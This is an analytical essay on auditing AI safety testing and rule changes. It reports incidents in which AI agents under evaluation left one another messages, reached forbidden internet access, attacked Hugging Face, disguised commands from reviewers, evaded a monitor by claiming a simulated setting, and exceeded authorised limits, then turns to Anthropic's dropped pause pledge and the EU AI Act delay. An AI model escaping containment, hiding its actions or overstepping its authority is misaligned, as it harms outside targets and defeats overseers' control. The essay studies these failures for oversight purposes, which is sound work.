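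OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents began leaving one another messages during training in mid-May, and an internal team saw some of this activity, including forbidden internet access, later that month. In early July the agents overloaded a shared system and it failed. The security staff who repaired it did not know the significance of the messages, so OpenAI closed some of the gaps and resumed testing. The attack began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments.

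Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August among a set of runs the search had overlooked, while gathering records for METR. It reported the incident in September, raising its total to four incidents and seven runs. By then it had searched about 481 million records, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

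This is reassuring, but two searches by the same company may share blind spots, and both relied on AI to read the records. In a separate check, Anthropic ran new monitoring software on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The software missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the software treated this as true. Some records may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

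The wider search also shows how easily an incident rate can fall without the models becoming any safer. Four incidents in 481 million records is less than one per 100 million, thousands of times lower than the rate in July. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of records, many of them from work that had nothing to do with hacking.

Missed incidents make testing look safer than it is, and a sudden effort to find them can make it look as if testing is becoming more dangerous. Most of the known cases came to light only after the Hugging Face breach prompted companies to look, so an auditor who compared the 2025 and 2026 counts would partly be measuring that effort. The public count is probably still incomplete. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies in another report.

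### What a test is worth

An auditor has to weigh this harm against the benefit of testing, which comes only from the decisions that results change. If a testing programme changes $n$ decisions a year, each change avoids harm worth $B$ on average, and the testing itself causes harm worth $K$, then:

$$C = nB - K$$

OpenAI appears to have made such a decision in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters) says the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

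The harm this decision avoided is very hard to estimate. An auditor would need to know how often the model would have exceeded its authority in public use, how much damage it would have done with the usual safeguards on, and how soon OpenAI would have noticed and withdrawn it. She would also need to know what people used instead. If they turned to a rival's model with the same fault, the decision may have prevented little. If OpenAI releases a corrected version three months later, she can count only the harm avoided in those three months and whatever the correction prevents afterwards.

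The attack on Hugging Face produced a victim, thousands of pages of logs and several investigations, but a cancelled release produces no incident for a database to list. An audit based on incident records would therefore find nearly all of the detected part of $K$ and almost none of $nB$, which would make testing look worse than it is.

Testing can also make a decision worse. If a dangerous model passes, its developer may release it sooner or with weaker safeguards than it would have without the test, which makes $B$ negative for that decision. Anthropic acknowledges that it later found more severe misbehaviour than its pre-release checks had indicated.

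Evidence was sometimes found too late. The January run contained a clear warning about Opus 4.6, but nobody had read the relevant part of the record, and Anthropic did not find the warning until August, when the model was already old. The test therefore could not affect the decision to release it. Reading more of the existing records would have made the testing more valuable without adding any risk to outsiders.

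### Better containment or better models

These incidents can be seen as failures by the testers to contain dangerous experiments. Anthropic took roughly this view in July, describing its cases as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them. Irregular also blames its own access controls. It says the website its customers' models attacked lacked several common protections, so most leading models could have broken in.

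The other interpretation is that the tests exposed a fault in the models that would have caused trouble elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, argues that an AI has failed if it tries to attack a target it should know is real, whether or not the attack succeeds. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI also concluded its breach was as much a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) as of security.

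Anthropic's later experiments support this second reading. The company restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and varied the evidence that the target was real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's statements that it was in a simulation.

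Public release might not have exposed the same danger, because released models have safeguards that the testers had switched off. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it had released, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* similarly states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. These are the companies' own findings, and Anthropic's is based on only three incidents. A classifier that missed half of all such attacks would still have a one-in-eight chance of blocking all three.

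But developers also run these models internally, with fewer safeguards than ordinary users face, and AISI warns that this use may cause harm too. At OpenAI, the agents first got online during training, about six weeks before the July test. Cancelling the test would have prevented that attack on Hugging Face, but the agents would still have tended to break out, and OpenAI would still not have grasped how serious that was. An auditor should therefore not attribute all the risk from such agents to evaluations.

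Stronger containment can also make tests less informative. AISI and Irregular both allowed internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing programme changes one decision a year, which avoids $20 million of harm, and that the tests themselves cause $5 million of damage a year. The programme's net contribution is then $15 million a year. Sealing off the tests cuts the damage to $0.5 million. If the sealed tests still change nine decisions every ten years, the net contribution rises to $17.5 million a year. If they are so unrealistic that they change only five, it falls to $9.5 million.

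In Anthropic's sealed simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The test therefore reproduced the behaviour and detected a large difference between models without endangering anyone. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may not apply to the real world.

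### Changes to testing

The testers have since changed their procedures. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default for this kind of test. It is also building finer controls on what agents can reach and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before every run, because somebody may register a matching web address after the test is written. Anthropic has set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards. OpenAI has restricted internet access and put more computing power into monitoring its agents' written reasoning. In August, it said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and the conditions for stopping them.

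Removing tasks that have no solution would be an easier improvement. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the exercise. Anthropic's models started looking elsewhere when they could not reach their fictional targets. AISI now checks that its tasks are solvable as intended. Removing unsolvable tasks should reduce the harm from tests of hacking skill without making them less realistic. It would not have prevented every case, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

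But agents in ordinary use will also be given impossible tasks, and developers need to know how their agents respond. Anthropic has added a deliberately unsolvable exercise to the tests it runs before releasing a model.

Outside investigators are still working on the earlier cases. Anthropic has given METR access to its staff and to records from beyond the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. AISI also intends to have METR review its test. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. The log would be most useful to an auditor if it also covered runs without incidents and recorded which runs had a working internet connection, which safeguards were on and whether anyone checked the record afterwards. The auditor could then compare incident rates under similar conditions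 before and after a change in procedure.

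## Deciding on a rule change when the baseline is uncertain

Developers and governments are changing rules without waiting for such records. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop developing and releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. In July, the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that this implied a pause if the measures were not ready in time. But even the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.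 The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the pledge, mainly arguing that total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them.

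Anthropic (2026) announced the change after two and a half years of the policy. The company says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But the danger thresholds proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act, and Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had passed one or only come close.

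The assessment reports failures openly, but it evaluates the policy as a whole, and the safeguards it counts as successes are still in force. An auditor of the pledge would need to know how much of the work on classifiers depended on the threat of a pause. She would also need three estimates that neither document gives: the chance that Anthropic would reach a threshold without adequate safeguards, the chance that it would then pause, and the harm a pause would prevent. With invented values of 40%, 25% and $10 billion, the pledge would prevent $1 billion of harm on average. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and if the chance of one were only 5%, the figure would fall to $200 million. The figure could be negative if a pause handed the lead to a careless rival.

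The pledge may also have made Anthropic's own risk assessments less reliable. The company could have to stop work if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, so it had an incentive not to declare this. An auditor should subtract any resulting harm from the pledge's contribution, but nobody has published evidence of how large that harm was.

### The duties that the EU postponed

The AI Act classes many systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit as high-risk and imposes duties on the companies behind them, including risk management, data standards and monitoring after sale. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The duties now starting in December 2027 were originally due to start on 2 August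 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups, calls the law a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". This timing also makes the change hard to audit, because nobody could have measured the effect of duties that nobody yet had to follow. Postponing the duties does not raise the current baseline. The added harm is whatever compliance would have prevented between the old date and the new one.

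Suppose the duties would prevent €30 million of harm a year if every company complied, but only half could have complied during a sixteen-month delay. The delay would then allow about €20 million of additional harm. If no company could have complied in that time, the delay would allow no additional harm. The case for postponement therefore depends partly on how many companies were ready, which somebody could find out by asking them.

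CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reports that, under its original proposal, the Commission could have moved the deadlines again, depending on how mature it judged the compliance arrangements to be. Besides readiness, lawmakers would also need an estimate of the harm that a company prevents once it complies.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the package that includes the Omnibus as the first stage of simplifying EU digital law, to be followed by a "fitness check" of the cumulative impact of existing legislation. The check may find overlapping duties that an audit of one rule at a time would miss. But it cannot measure what the high-risk duties achieve while they are suspended, and lawmakers chose the new dates without waiting for its results.

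### Small steps from a rising baseline

Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge depends on what its competitors do, and companies that reason this way can each add a little risk until the total is large. Suppose three developers take turns to release models. Each allows itself to release a model that adds less than $10 million a year to the expected harm from everything already available. (The figures are invented.)

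| Release | Developer | Annual harm before ($ million) | Annual harm after ($ million) | Increase the developer reports ($ million) | Increase since the start ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | 108 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | B | 108 | 117 | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | C | 117 | 126 | 9 | 26 |
| 4 | A | 126 | 135 | 9 | 35 |
| 5 | B | 135 | 144 | 9 | 44 |
| 6 | C | 144 | 153 | 9 | 53 |

Every release passes the test, yet annual harm rises by more than half. If the limit applied to the increase since the start, B's first model would already fail. A few words in a company's policy can determine which baseline it uses. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to a world "without generative AI", which is a fixed baseline. OpenAI's thresholds don't specify a baseline.

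The marginal risks of existing models can also add up to much less than the total harm they cause, even when nobody releases anything new. Suppose three equally capable models together cause $60 million of harm a year, and criminals can easily switch between them. If one developer withdrew its model, most of its criminal users would move to the other two, and annual harm would fall by only $2 million. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of $2 million, which adds up to $6 million across the three, although withdrawing all three models would prevent $60 million.

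A company acting alone can prevent only the $2 million, so it should base its decision on that figure. A government that can bind all three companies should use the $60 million. Anthropic may therefore be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but a legislator should not conclude that a pause binding on everyone would also achieve little.

The problem gets worse if companies include models that their rivals have not yet released in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If company A believes company B will release a similar model next month, A will attribute only one month of additional harm to its own release. B can reason the same way about A, and both could then release models that neither would have released if it had expected the other to wait.

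Anthropic's new policy offers some protection against this. The company promises to disclose when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a marginal-risk argument is a major part of a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. These steps would make a rise in total risk more visible but would not stop it, and Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would alarm the public as much as a pause would.

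A regulator could fix the baseline at a particular date and track the cumulative increase in risk, as the NRC expects nuclear plant owners to do for their own changes. In AI, the increases come from several companies, so somebody has to add them up and be able to refuse the next increase. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, with a shared way of measuring it, which outsiders could check now and a regulator could enforce later.

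### Measure first or act now

One argument for measuring before changing any rule is that an effective rule can look unnecessary. If a filter stops every serious attack, for example, the incident record will be empty. Measuring first also makes it harder to choose a convenient standard afterwards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they see an estimate of it, and that setting the limit in advance can prevent this.

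Those who would change a rule without waiting for an audit reply that AI develops faster than audits can be completed. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk, but says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A bad rule also does damage while people study it. Anthropic's original policy called for a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months. The company found that this schedule led its teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Waiting for a formal audit would have prolonged the less thorough testing.

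This is a good example of acting quickly, but Anthropic had followed the three-month rule for about a year and had seen its effects. Nobody had similar experience with the pause pledge, which Anthropic never had to carry out, or with the EU's high-risk duties. The case for acting without a formal audit is much stronger when the people who follow a rule can describe its effects.

Rapid AI progress is also a weak reason for loosening rules in particular. If audits go out of date quickly, so does evidence that a safeguard is worth little. A filter that made hardly any difference to novices using 2025 models may matter a lot with 2026 models.

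### What an audit is worth

Decision theorists have a way to calculate whether it is worth waiting for more evidence, called the *value of information*. Suppose a regulator could save $5 million a year by dropping a rule. She thinks it equally likely that the rule prevents $1 million or $20 million of harm a year. The expected loss from dropping it is:

$$0.5 \times \$1\text{ million} + 0.5 \times \$20\text{ million} = \$10.5\text{ million}$$

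This is more than $5 million, so she keeps the rule. Now suppose she could learn from a perfect audit which figure is right. If it is $20 million, she keeps the rule anyway, so the audit gains her nothing. If it is $1 million, she drops the rule and is $4 million a year better off. There is a 50% chance of that, so the audit is worth at most $2 million a year. If new models make the result obsolete after two years, she should pay no more than $4 million for it in total.

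An imperfect audit is worth much less. Suppose the audit has an 80% chance of identifying the true figure, whichever it is. After a result of $1 million, there is still a 20% chance that the rule prevents $20 million, so the expected loss from dropping it is $4.8 million. She would drop the rule but gain only $0.2 million a year, and she has an even chance of getting that result, so the audit is worth $0.1 million a year. If its accuracy were below about 79%, she would keep the rule whatever the result, and the audit would be worth nothing. Present AI risk models rely heavily on guesses, so some audits would probably fall below that accuracy.

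By the same arithmetic, waiting for an audit costs nothing in this example, because keeping the rule is the best she can do on today's evidence. If the rule instead cost $12 million a year, she would do better to drop it today, and keeping it for a year while she waited for an audit would cost her $1.5 million on average. But a perfect audit would then be worth $4 million for each year its result held, because it might stop her from dropping a rule that prevents $20 million of harm. Even if the result held for only one year, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the audit cost less than $2.5 million.

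A small chance of catastrophe changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rule prevents an average of $5 billion of harm a year, for instance by removing a 1 in 20 annual chance of a $100 billion disaster. There is also a 49.5% chance that it prevents $1 million a year and a 49.5% chance that it prevents $20 million a year.

| Annual cost of the rule | Chance that it prevents $5 billion a year | Expected loss from dropping it ($ million a year) | Best decision without an audit | Most a perfect audit is worth ($ million a year) |
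|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | 10.5 | Keep | 2.0 |
| $12 million | None | 10.5 | Drop | 4.0 |
| $5 million | 1% | 60.4 | Keep | 2.0 |
| $12 million | 1% | 60.4 | Keep | 5.4 |

The 1% chance of the catastrophic case accounts for $50 million of the $60.4 million and reverses the decision on the more expensive rule. A perfect audit is still worth about $2 million a year for the cheaper rule, but it would have to detect the catastrophic case, which a real audit probably could not do. Suppose an audit based on ordinary incidents always distinguishes $1 million from $20 million, but is equally likely to give either result if the rule is preventing catastrophes. After a result of $1 million, the chance of the catastrophic case is still 1%, and dropping the rule would still cost about $51 million a year on average. The regulator would keep the rule after either result, so she has no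 reason to pay for the audit.

To drop the $5 million rule after such a result, she would need to be confident that the chance of the catastrophic case was below about 1 in 1,250. She can't estimate that chance from ordinary incidents, so she would need evidence about the catastrophe itself, such as whether a model can carry out the steps an attacker would need and whether the safeguard blocks them.

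Anthropic's pledge was mostly about catastrophes of this kind, so ordinary incident counts would have been little help in deciding whether to keep it. Most of the EU's high-risk duties concern more frequent harms, such as unfair rejections by hiring software. An audit of those duties could give a useful answer within a few years, but only after companies start to follow them.

### Numbers that can justify looser rules

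The 1% in the last example was arbitrary. If the regulator had used 0.01%, the expected loss from dropping the rule would be about $11 million a year, so she would drop the $12 million rule instead of keeping it. No audit could easily show which percentage was right, so whoever chooses it more or less makes the decision. This is why some critics distrust numerical baselines, especially when the person choosing the numbers wants a looser rule.

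*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges, as an objection to its own proposal, that a company has an incentive to produce a low risk estimate if it may proceed only when the estimate is below a limit. An uncertain method makes a low estimate easier to produce, and the calculation then makes it look more plausible than it is. Williams and Freund see the same incentive in the old exception to Anthropic's pledge. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and used the exception to continue, it would have had a reason to call the additional risk small even when it wasn't.

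Recent changes to nuclear regulation have provoked a similar dispute. AI companies want far more electricity than the grid can supply, and *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, argues that their demands have put regulators under pressure to approve reactors faster. Guerra and Khlaaf say that governments are discarding two long-standing principles without evidence or tested alternatives. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion. The other is the requirement to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. They expect political pressure to skew cost-benefit analysis, so that the public accepts more radiation in return for benefits that nobody has demonstrated.

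Supporters of the changes could fairly reply that the old principles also go beyond the evidence, because studies of people exposed to very low doses can't determine how much harm those doses do. But this uncertainty doesn't show that a looser standard would be safe, so the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case.

Guerra and Khlaaf credit the 1975 reactor study with making plants safer by drawing attention to unlikely sequences of failures, so they don't reject risk calculations as such. They object to who chooses the standard and under what pressure. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who separated questions that science can answer from questions about how much risk the public will accept. An auditor who estimates that dropping a rule would cause two more deaths a year still can't calculate whether cheaper electricity justifies those deaths.

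By contrast, Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026) argue for using more numbers in *Nuclear power's new rule book*. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, requires the NRC to regulate efficiently as well as safely. In the same year, the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Joslin and colleagues expect judges to read "efficient" as requiring a cost-benefit analysis. They recommend that the NRC use PRA to supply the safety figures for that analysis, because a court could overturn a rule if the agency had not shown that its benefits exceed its costs.

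They go further and argue that defence in depth and safety margins partly conflict with efficiency, because an extra layer may cost more than the harm it prevents. That may be true of some layers, but a PRA that leaves out a hazard also leaves out any protection the layers give against it. If the NRC had valued spare pumps on high ground using a model without large floods, the pumps would have looked wasteful.

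Companies would still have an incentive to understate risk even if they stopped using numbers, since a company that wants to release a model can call the risk "low" as easily as it can write 0.01%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes a compromise in which estimates inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the limit might oblige a company to run further tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to refuse permission. A low estimate alone would not be enough to approve a release. The paper also suggests asking different experts to estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single person can control the overall estimate.

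This compromise fits the quality of the evidence, but a decision-maker can also use the word "inform" as an excuse to ignore an unwelcome estimate. She could guard against that by explaining in writing why she departed from an estimate, whether it favoured a looser or a stricter rule.

### Ways to change a rule

A regulator who can't get a reliable estimate can still limit the damage from a wrong decision, for example by running a reversible trial. Suppose she suspends the $5 million rule for a tenth of users for one year. Without the catastrophic case, the trial saves $0.5 million and causes $1.05 million of expected harm, a net cost of $0.55 million. If she learns from it which estimate is right, that knowledge is worth up to $2 million in each later year, so the trial is a good investment. With a 1% chance of the catastrophic case, the trial's net cost rises to about $5.5 million, and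 a single year would probably reveal nothing about catastrophes. Trials therefore suit rules against frequent, moderate harms.

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would give the EU more room for such experiments. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, it would create an EU-level "sandbox" from 2028, in which companies can try out systems under supervision. It would also let more providers of high-risk systems test them in real conditions outside a sandbox. Regulators could learn a lot from these tests if some companies followed the postponed duties and similar companies did not. But some changes can't be tried out, such as letting developers publish a model for anyone to download, because a published model can't be taken back.

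An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts, but its effect depends on what expires. If a relaxation expires, the old rule returns unless somebody makes a new case for suspending it. The EU's postponement works roughly like this, because the duties start on fixed dates unless lawmakers intervene again. Companies may expect another delay and not prepare, and their lack of preparation then becomes an argument for another delay. CADE warned that the original proposal would give businesses no firm date to plan for.

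If a rule expires, its protection ends unless somebody renews it. Expiry is a sensible way to get rid of requirements to file reports that nobody reads. It is dangerous for a rule against rare catastrophes, because at every renewal its opponents can say that no catastrophe has happened.

The regulator could also introduce a replacement before she removes a rule. Anthropic did something like this in February, when it dropped the pledge but introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and kept its existing safeguards in force. These steps led Williams and Freund to view the change more favourably. But the pledge was meant to stop a dangerous release, and a report reduces that risk only if its readers can persuade the company to act. A closer substitute might have been a rule that the board must approve any model above a certain level of capability, which Williams and Freund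 say Anthropic could easily have added. Running the old and new rules together for a time takes more work, but it lets an auditor see which dangers the new rule misses.

None of these methods settles what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. One answer is to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the change. The proposer usually has the strongest motive to gather evidence, and a company often knows more about its models than a regulator does. In the value-of-information example, someone proposing to drop the $5 million rule would have to show that the chance that the rule prevents $20 million a year in harm is below about 21%, assuming that catastrophe is out of the question.

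Joslin and colleagues describe a practical method for assessing new reactor designs that lack operating data. The analyst starts by assuming that the worst accident is certain to happen. If the design still passes the cost-benefit test, no further work is needed. Otherwise, the analyst replaces the worst-case assumptions with better estimates wherever she can support them. Someone proposing a rule change could likewise start with the highest plausible value for the rule, and would then need evidence for each reduction in that value.

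Applied strictly, this would also protect rules that do nothing or cause harm, just because they came first. A test that gives models live internet access might survive for years while its critics tried to prove it was dangerous. The burden of proof should therefore be lighter when a change is easy to reverse and the worst outcome is moderate, and heavier when a mistake could be catastrophic or permanent. Regulators could apply the same standard to new rules, requiring less proof for a temporary restriction than for a permanent one, since they could lift the temporary one if it turned out to be useless.

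Someone independent also needs to judge whether the proposer has met the burden of proof. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. It announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, and a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. If Anthropic had published a draft a month or two earlier, with its estimate of what the pledge was worth, outside critics could have examined the case for dropping the pledge while it was still in force.
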